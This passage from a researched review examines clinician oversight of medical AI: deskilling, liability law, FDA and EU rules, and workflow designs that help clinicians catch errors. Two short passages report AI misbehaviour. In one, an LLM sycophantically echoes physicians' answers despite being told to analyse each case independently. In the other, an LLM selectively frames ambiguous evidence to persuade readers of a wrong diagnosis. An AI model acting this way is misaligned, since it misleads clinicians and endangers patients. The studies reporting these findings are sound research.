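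Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, the ones a less attentive doctor might miss. Because AI made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians, they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

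Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. Doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could hide a loss of skill. A temporary drop in vigilance among doctors who use AI regularly remains plausible, but a lasting loss of skill looks less likely. None of this research covers LLMs, and Sánchez notes that the Polish result cannot show whether other specialties have the same problem.

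### Trainees who never learn the skill

An expert who loses a skill might recover it with practice, but a trainee who always works with AI might never acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the trainee's problem "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from "mis-skilling", in which clinicians learn the AI's errors as if they were correct.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the resident reads the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI system supplies both the classification and the plan, the resident may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. A resident trained this way might be unable to offer a better plan when the AI's is wrong.

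The best evidence that using AI may erode skill comes from outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who solved 12 problems with AI did better than a control group, but they solved fewer problems and skipped more once they lost access to it. This effect appeared within one session, so it doesn't show that people fail to learn over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a longer experiment with high-school students. Unrestricted AI improved their maths practice but lowered their later scores when they worked without it, while an AI tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided the harm.

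Evidence from medical trainees is scarce but so far mostly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors spent slightly longer looking and found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. With only three doctors in each group and no randomisation, the AI-trained doctors may simply have been more careful people, and the large number of patients doesn't rule that out.

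In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds on a model while AI showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They did better than a control group and kept that advantage in tests without the guidance.

These tools show a trainee where to look or how to move, as a teacher would, but the trainee still does the work. An LLM that gives the trainee a finished diagnosis could instead prevent them from ever developing the skill, a risk known as never-skilling. *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* (Monnerat) summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper on the subject and cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found too few comparable educational outcomes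 to combine. The fear of never-skilling is reasonable, but there is little clinical evidence for or against it.

### Can clinicians protect their skill?

Researchers have proposed several remedies, and the one tested most clearly in clinicians is having them judge a case before they see the AI's analysis. AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, describes guidance that students should use their brain first and check AI second. In the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first scored no higher in the end than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Judging first may still preserve skill, since the doctor has to do the reasoning each time, but the trial did not test physicians months later without AI. Judging first also gives a hospital a record of what its doctors think unaided, which helps show whether they improve on the tool.

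Regular unaided practice is the most obvious answer to deskilling, and van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. But in the Polish study, endoscopists did 47% of the colonoscopies unaided after the tool arrived. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, for instance if a second reader or the AI reviewed the recording afterwards and showed the doctor what they had missed.

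*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, proposes restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. But in Norway the inexperienced endoscopists were the ones who found more polyps with AI, so withholding it from them could mean missed polyps. A supervisor could instead let the trainee finish looking and then use the AI as a second check.

Simulated AI errors would give clinicians practice they rarely get at work, where a doctor may never learn which outputs were wrong. A teacher could mix wrong outputs into old cases and explain each error afterwards. Sketchy, which sells medical teaching software, reports that the *Nature Medicine* paper recommends assessing learners on whether they can catch, explain and correct errors in AI reasoning.

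Researchers have often tested clinicians with planted errors, but mainly to measure automation bias. Those studies do not show that practising on planted errors reduces the bias. Training exercises would also need plenty of correct outputs, or clinicians could learn to expect far more errors than the real tool makes.

Skill checks could show which doctors need practice, though they do not restore skill. van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. An individual doctor's routine caseload is too small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from that doctor before the change and 800 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A fixed set of recorded cases with known answers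 would be more practical, because every doctor would be tested on the same adenomas and the hospital could choose how many difficult ones to include.

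## Who answers for a supervised decision, and what does the law require?

The clinician who makes the final decision usually answers for it, even when AI advice shaped it, although a hospital or insurer often pays. Holding the clinician responsible is fair when they had a real chance to catch the mistake, but much less fair when the developer or hospital made it nearly impossible to catch. US and EU rules depend on clinicians being able to question what the software recommends, so the rules protect patients only if hospitals give clinicians the means to do so.

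### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and injured them as a result. The endocrinologist with the disputed cyst could face a claim for deferring to the software despite seeing a cyst, if an unnecessary biopsy causes bleeding, or for dismissing the software's warning, if a cancer is missed.

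English courts decide what counts as acceptable care mainly by two precedents. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Under *Bolitho*, a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. No case law has yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI, according to *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. Doctors may not yet have a settled opinion about when to trust a new tool.

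The standard may also change as tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision. It adds that once an accurate tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring it. In 2019, legal scholars in the US raised the opposite worry, that a doctor who follows unusual AI advice might be more exposed to liability because negligence law favours standard care.

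Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation helps a clinician only if the recommendation then matches the decision. If it differs, the clinician faces the same choice as before.

Professional regulators have started to receive complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI. HSJ (2026), a British health-service news outlet, found that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the other six at the initial assessment. The nurses' regulator had received five referrals. These numbers are very small, and a complaint does not show that the clinician did anything wrong.

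### How mock jurors judge the choice

Without court decisions, the best evidence on how people would judge these cases comes from experiments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and added German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas lay juries commonly decide US cases.

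Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
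|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Overrode it | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher for following the AI, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by about 0.3 points. The doctor who overrode the AI to give an unusual dose received the lowest rating. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice to be about equally reasonable.

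Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI, and that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. This incentive can weaken supervision, because a doctor who expects more blame for overriding the AI has a reason to approve its output even when they suspect it is wrong for the patient.

The effect is modest, though. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, and 0.4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study used one story about a drug dose, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. The researchers also excluded almost half of the US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. Because the patient always came to harm, the results cannot show whether overriding AI makes a lawsuit more likely.

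### Why claims reach the clinician first

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame for recommendations they did not produce and cannot fully understand, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a car whose self-driving system gives up control less than a second before a crash.

Their argument rests on how much easier it is to sue a clinician than a developer in England:

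- A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The patient does not have to trace the injury back through the hospital's purchase of the tool to the way the developer built it.
- If the clinician is at fault, the employer is liable too. This "vicarious liability" gives the patient a defendant who can pay.
- A product liability claim against the developer requires proof of a defect, which could take costly expert work if the AI is opaque.
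- The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Courts also assess the defect as of the time of supply, which leaves out later updates.

A clinician who is held liable can ask the developer to pay part of the damages, but would face the same difficulties of proof, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

NHS Resolution expects patients to be far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the AI's developer. Its schemes cover clinicians who use AI to treat NHS patients in the course of their work, even if they use it outside approved processes. They do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence.

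So an NHS hospital doctor is unlikely to pay the damages, and "liability sink" describes who gets blamed more accurately than who pays. Blame still matters, because vicarious liability depends on finding that an individual did wrong, and Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in safety incidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Clinicians often cope by learning from what happened, which is harder if nobody can explain why the AI made its mistake.

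*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a hospital could create this situation. The hospital buys a fast, accurate decision support tool and asks its doctors to check the tool's output instead of assessing each patient fully. Because checking takes less time, the hospital also gives them more patients. The doctors soon have only moments for each case and approve almost everything. If one of them then approves a harmful recommendation, the record shows a doctor's mistake, even though the hospital's schedule made it likely.

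### The case for keeping clinicians responsible

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a literature review, found 13 papers arguing that the clinician should remain responsible. Some argued this because current AI is not yet reliable or explainable enough to take over the decision. Two papers pointed out that clinicians keep the responsibility even though vendors, developers and workflow designers are gaining influence over the decision.

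The WHO opposes completely exempting clinicians from responsibility because responsibility gives them a reason to check the system's output. The endocrinologist is also the only person who can notice that this patient's nodule looks like a cyst.

Patients benefit too, since suing a developer is expensive and slow. A rule that protected clinicians without making anyone else easier to sue would leave some injured patients with no compensation. In England and Wales, patients cannot sue the software itself because AI has no legal personality, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

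Clinicians can be responsible for their decisions without being to blame for every error. NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether they used it in line with their training and its approval, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. A doctor who ignored a clear warning on the label would do badly on these questions, while one who followed a tool that had worked well for years, and had no sign that anything was wrong, should do much better. The GMC's position that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI is reasonable if people read it this way.

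### Ways to share liability

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility by what each party can control. Developers would answer for defining the tool's intended use, documenting its limits and validating updates. Hospitals would answer for choosing the tool, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring results. Clinicians would answer for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition.

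Lawton and colleagues discuss several other options. One, from Smith and Fotheringham, is an insurance pool that clinicians and developers both pay into. Another is to treat the AI legally as a member of the clinical team, so that whoever "employs" it answers for its conduct.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide duties by control | Whoever failed in their duty | People answer for what they could have prevented | The patient has to find out which duty failed |
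| Insurance pool | Clinicians and developers, through premiums | Spreads the cost of large claims | Gives developers little reason to improve safety unless premiums reflect risk |
| Product liability that covers software | Developer | Reaches the company that can fix the fault | Proving the defect remains expensive |
| Hospital liability for unsafe systems | Hospital | Reaches decisions about staffing, training and purchasing | The hospital may be unable to inspect the model |
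| Treat AI as a team member | Hospital or developer | No individual clinician has to be at fault | Nobody has settled whether to compare the AI with a reasonable AI or a reasonable clinician |

The EU adopted a directive in 2024 that extends product liability to software, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The most practical arrangement is probably to make the hospital liable first, without requiring the patient to prove that an individual clinician was at fault, and to let the hospital recover money from the developer if the tool was defective. The patient would have one defendant who can pay, and the hospital would have a reason to avoid schedules like the one at the imaginary clinic. Hospitals would need good contracts for this to work. NHS Resolution already advises NHS organisations to require manufacturers to carry adequate indemnity cover and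 to agree in advance how the organisation can recover its costs.

### Is the clinician's review mostly nominal?

Sharing liability would compensate patients more fairly but would not make supervision better at preventing harm. Several critics argued in 2026 that a clinician's review often does little to protect patients.

In *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues call keeping a clinician in the loop a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They argue that it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software.

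In a *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection, according to the summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*. They argue that it fails because AI can spread existing inequalities on a very large scale, a single reviewer is unlikely to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and clinicians work under pressures that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

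The first two reasons are especially strong because they would apply even to a careful doctor with plenty of time. If a tool underestimates pain in older women from one ethnic minority, for example, the pattern would be visible only across many patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want community-owned governance bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and legal liability for the institutions that design and deploy them. They would keep clinicians involved, but with AI as one input to their deliberations.

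However, "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. In the Kenyan clinics, review was more than a formality, although clinicians stopped less than half of the LLM's potentially harmful advice.

Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. Regulators can test a product centrally and hospitals can test it locally, but both leave much of the work to the clinician using it. In the long term, according to The Regulatory Review, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work with minimal supervision, including in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples of the systems' output.

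This would make developers prove that a tool is safe without assuming that a doctor will catch its mistakes. Even a hospital that planned to keep doctors supervising the tool would learn how much depended on them. The proposal's weakness is that it needs regulators who can run demanding tests and hospitals that will pay for audits, and many hospitals already struggle to do local testing.

### Four conditions for real supervision

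Others would keep the arrangement but improve it. In a commentary described in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen accept that a clinician's involvement is not enough by itself. They argue that supervision protects patients when the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice.

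Each condition is easy to lose, as the thyroid clinic illustrates:

| Condition | What the endocrinologist needs | How the hospital could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that the tool sometimes scores cysts as suspicious | Installing an update without explaining what it changed |
| Time | A few minutes to look at the nodule again | Booking extra patients because the tool is fast |
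| Authority | Freedom to reject the flag | Requiring a manager's approval for every override |
| Practical ability to intervene | A way to change the result before it takes effect | Letting the software book the biopsy automatically |

Strength in one condition does not make up for a gap in another. An expert with full authority but only 20 seconds per patient will still miss things, and so will an unhurried doctor who doesn't know that the tool confuses cysts with tumours. This is why van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for all four conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement.

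The commentary offers a framework but no evidence that hospitals meeting its four conditions have fewer accidents. The experiments on automation bias are a reason for caution, since some participants followed wrong advice despite having training and reasonable time. The conditions are best seen as the minimum for supervision, and meeting them does not guarantee that it will succeed.

They also suggest that, in fairness, a hospital should bear most of the responsibility if it denied a clinician one of the conditions and that contributed to the error. Tambone and colleagues similarly argue that people should not be held responsible simply because they signed off at the end of an algorithmic process.

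### The US test for unregulated software

In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG tracing.
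2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

Thyroid ultrasound software analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and is a device, however well its output is explained. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure from a patient's diagnosis, test results and published guidelines can meet all four criteria. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers cannot qualify, because the advice goes to them without passing through a health professional.

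The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how developers can meet the fourth criterion. They should state the software's purpose, the patients it suits and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether it fits their own patients. For each patient, the software should point out relevant gaps, such as a missing or unexpected test result. The FDA wants the most important information first so that explanations do not overwhelm the reader.

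Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly. Several pairs of examples in the guidance show where it draws the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
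|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

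The software on the left gives only one recommendation, so the FDA would normally treat it as failing the third criterion. But the agency will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The same approach can apply to software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which is close to what many clinicians ask LLMs to do.

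The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the developer intends and provides, not what clinicians do. Developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but only "in some cases". A product with a clear explanation could therefore escape regulation even if hardly anyone reads the explanation. Excluding urgent decisions also leaves much of the problem unsolved, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though they had more than 12 minutes per case. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers can use other methods to meet the criterion.

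### What the EU will require of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. It classes most clinical AI as "high-risk", and Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the AI Act's human oversight requirement to software that rules out prostate cancer on some MRI scans. The software would have to send uncertain scans to a radiologist, and users would have to be able to do the same when an image was poor or didn't seem to match the result. The amount of oversight must be proportionate to the risk. But Giorgetti and colleagues note that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight effective.

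In their paper *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe hospitals' own duties under the law. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also follow the system's instructions for use, monitor its performance and keep logs. Under Article 27, some hospitals must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

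These duties come close to the four conditions of van de Sande and colleagues. Competence and training supply knowledge, Article 26 requires authority, and the design rules in Article 14 should make intervention possible, but time has no clear equivalent. A hospital that gave its doctors 30 seconds per case could argue that it had trained and authorised them, although a regulator might reply that it had not given them the necessary support.

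The Act is a safety law and does not determine who compensates an injured patient. Giorgetti and colleagues still expect it to affect liability, because it makes the physician a supervisor, and people tend to blame supervisors for what they fail to stop. The Act could also help clinicians, who could cite a hospital's failure to train them as evidence that the hospital was at fault.

None of this applies yet to AI in medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in June 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's announcement, published by EEAS as *Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission will also be able to limit the Act's application where a sector's own laws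 already have similar requirements.

Until 2028, patients will depend on the EU's existing medical device law, which does not specifically require human oversight. It includes a general requirement for safety mechanisms, which might imply that users can override a device, but it does not define a supervisor's duties. The AI Act differs so much on this point that the Commission would have a weak case for setting aside the Act's Article 14 as a duplicate.

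Many hospitals need the extra time the delay gives them. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### UK policy

NHS guidance in England states that a healthcare professional must take the final decision when AI supports it. The UK has no equivalent of Article 14, but it is considering broader reform. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation is sufficient. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent the public or the profession. The minutes of the National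 AI Commission show that the commissioners agreed unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. As summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they include:

- staged authorisation, in which a new model first works under close supervision and earns wider use by performing well
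- monitoring throughout a device's working life
- public access to safety information about specific devices, including incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA

Staged authorisation is promising because a regulator could use the first stage to test how often clinicians catch a model's mistakes, before thousands more patients depend on that supervision. The commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, a recommendation that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

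The commission was less decisive about liability. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims. She welcomed the commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but it is right that product liability law gives patients a poor route to compensation when software is at fault.

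The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) is only advice, and it states that a cross-government response will follow separately.

In the meantime, NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of a tool was used, how the clinician considered its output, and any reasons for following or overriding it. Asking for reasons in both cases is sensible, because clinicians who had to justify only their overrides would save time by accepting the AI's answer.

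## How should tools and workflows be designed so that supervision works?

Good design directs a clinician's limited attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong and leaves enough time to check them. Warning signals, well-timed alerts and asking clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output all show some promise. Each has drawbacks, usually that it takes time or tries clinicians' patience, and how well each works depends on how the hospital runs the tool.

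### Who answers first

A clinician who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. An endocrinologist who has already written "cyst" will notice when the software reports a suspicious nodule, and has a reason to ask why. One who sees the software's report first may search the scan for features that fit it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested showing people an AI's answer before or after they made their own judgment. The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its answer first. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the AI's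 answer first and an LLM explained it.

The trial by Everett and colleagues seems to support showing physicians the AI's analysis first. Physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), although overall scores did not clearly differ. The physicians who saw it first also took about a minute less per case, but this difference could be due to chance.

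These results are compatible, because deferring to a good AI can raise clinicians' average scores even as they miss more of its errors. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored well on its own, so their physicians had a lot to gain from deferring. A hospital that wants clinicians to catch the AI's errors should have them judge each case before seeing its answer. If the hospital mainly wants better decisions on average, and the AI is very good, showing the AI's answer first may work better.

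Having the clinician judge first can also bias the AI's second opinion. The AI in this trial often repeated the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, connects this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Developers could prevent this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the clinician's.

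### Pauses and prompts

Asking for the clinician's answer first is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

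According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

People also tend to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor who must justify every decision will soon paste in the same sentence each time. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) raise the further problem that prompts to reflect depend on people recognising when a question is beyond their expertise. They propose varying the warnings with the user's expertise, but they have tested this only on language models, not on people.

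A hospital could limit the annoyance by interrupting clinicians only when they disagree with the AI. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tried this with 96 physicians in four equal groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could then revise their answer.

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
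|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| They bore full responsibility | 59.6% |
| They and the AI's developers shared it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder appeared when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The results suggest that it made physicians more selective, rather than simply more likely to copy a strong model. Physicians who received the reminder changed their diagnoses more often than the first group. Those who shared responsibility equally did too, but they were right less often. Each group had only 24 people.

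Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference. This weakens the argument that responsibility makes clinicians check more carefully, though nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit. The reminder cannot appear when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, and Liu and Wu warn that clinicians may start ignoring it over time.

### Signals of uncertainty

A warning signal shows the clinician which answers need the most scrutiny. The randomised trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted, clinically significant errors.

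Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues: a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating with a traffic light for that particular recommendation. The trial's registration describes how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings:

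- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 40% would average 70% and turn the light red.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, so if the cues helped only in the three flawed cases, the gain there would be about 15 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy statement, because physicians saw both or neither.

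The main doubt is whether the light would work as well on real errors as on planted ones. One of the three rating models had also given the advice. It had not made the planted errors itself, so it may have found them easy to spot. If ChatGPT makes a real mistake, it may well repeat it when rating the answer, and other models may share it. The trial is good evidence that physicians can use a warning, but weaker evidence that a hospital can produce one when the AI makes a real error.

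A green light on a wrong answer could discourage a clinician from checking it, so the researchers kept a standard safety warning on display even when the light was green. If most recommendations get an orange light, clinicians will learn to ignore it.

### Explanations that persuade

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A marked spot on a scan meets that condition more easily than an LLM's diagnosis does.

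A persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject because the evidence in it is selected to fit the answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an image model made the diagnosis and an LLM then wrote reasons for it. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the LLM presented ambiguous features, such as a mismatch between the mole's two halves, as signs of cancer. Someone who checks the photograph may see that the halves do differ slightly and conclude that the diagnosis is right. To reject it, they would have to know how much asymmetry is normal and look for evidence that the LLM left out.

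Members of the public were easily persuaded by the AI's predictions. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with an explanation from an LLM. Correct predictions raised it by 8.6 and 13.4 points respectively.

Physicians resisted wrong explanations better. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. However, without AI they had named the correct condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

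Radiologists, by contrast, did best with a long explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without an LLM, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Change in accuracy compared with no LLM | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
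|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, agreement means choosing GPT-4's first suggestion.)

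Radiologists were most likely to stick with a wrong answer when GPT-4 gave them a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, so readers stop considering anything that is not on it. This is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The list may not have had that effect here because GPT-4 supplied the alternatives, so the radiologists didn't have to think of them themselves.

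The benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems smaller on closer inspection. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list), which probably explains some of the gain. The format still had an advantage after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness. It had no significant effect among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this restriction left fewer cases in which advice could make a difference.

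The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so asking clinicians which one they like is a poor way to choose. A developer should test how often each format leads clinicians to accept wrong answers.

### An AI that checks the clinician

With AI Consult, an LLM tool in Kenya, the clinician makes the decisions and the AI looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed the tool.

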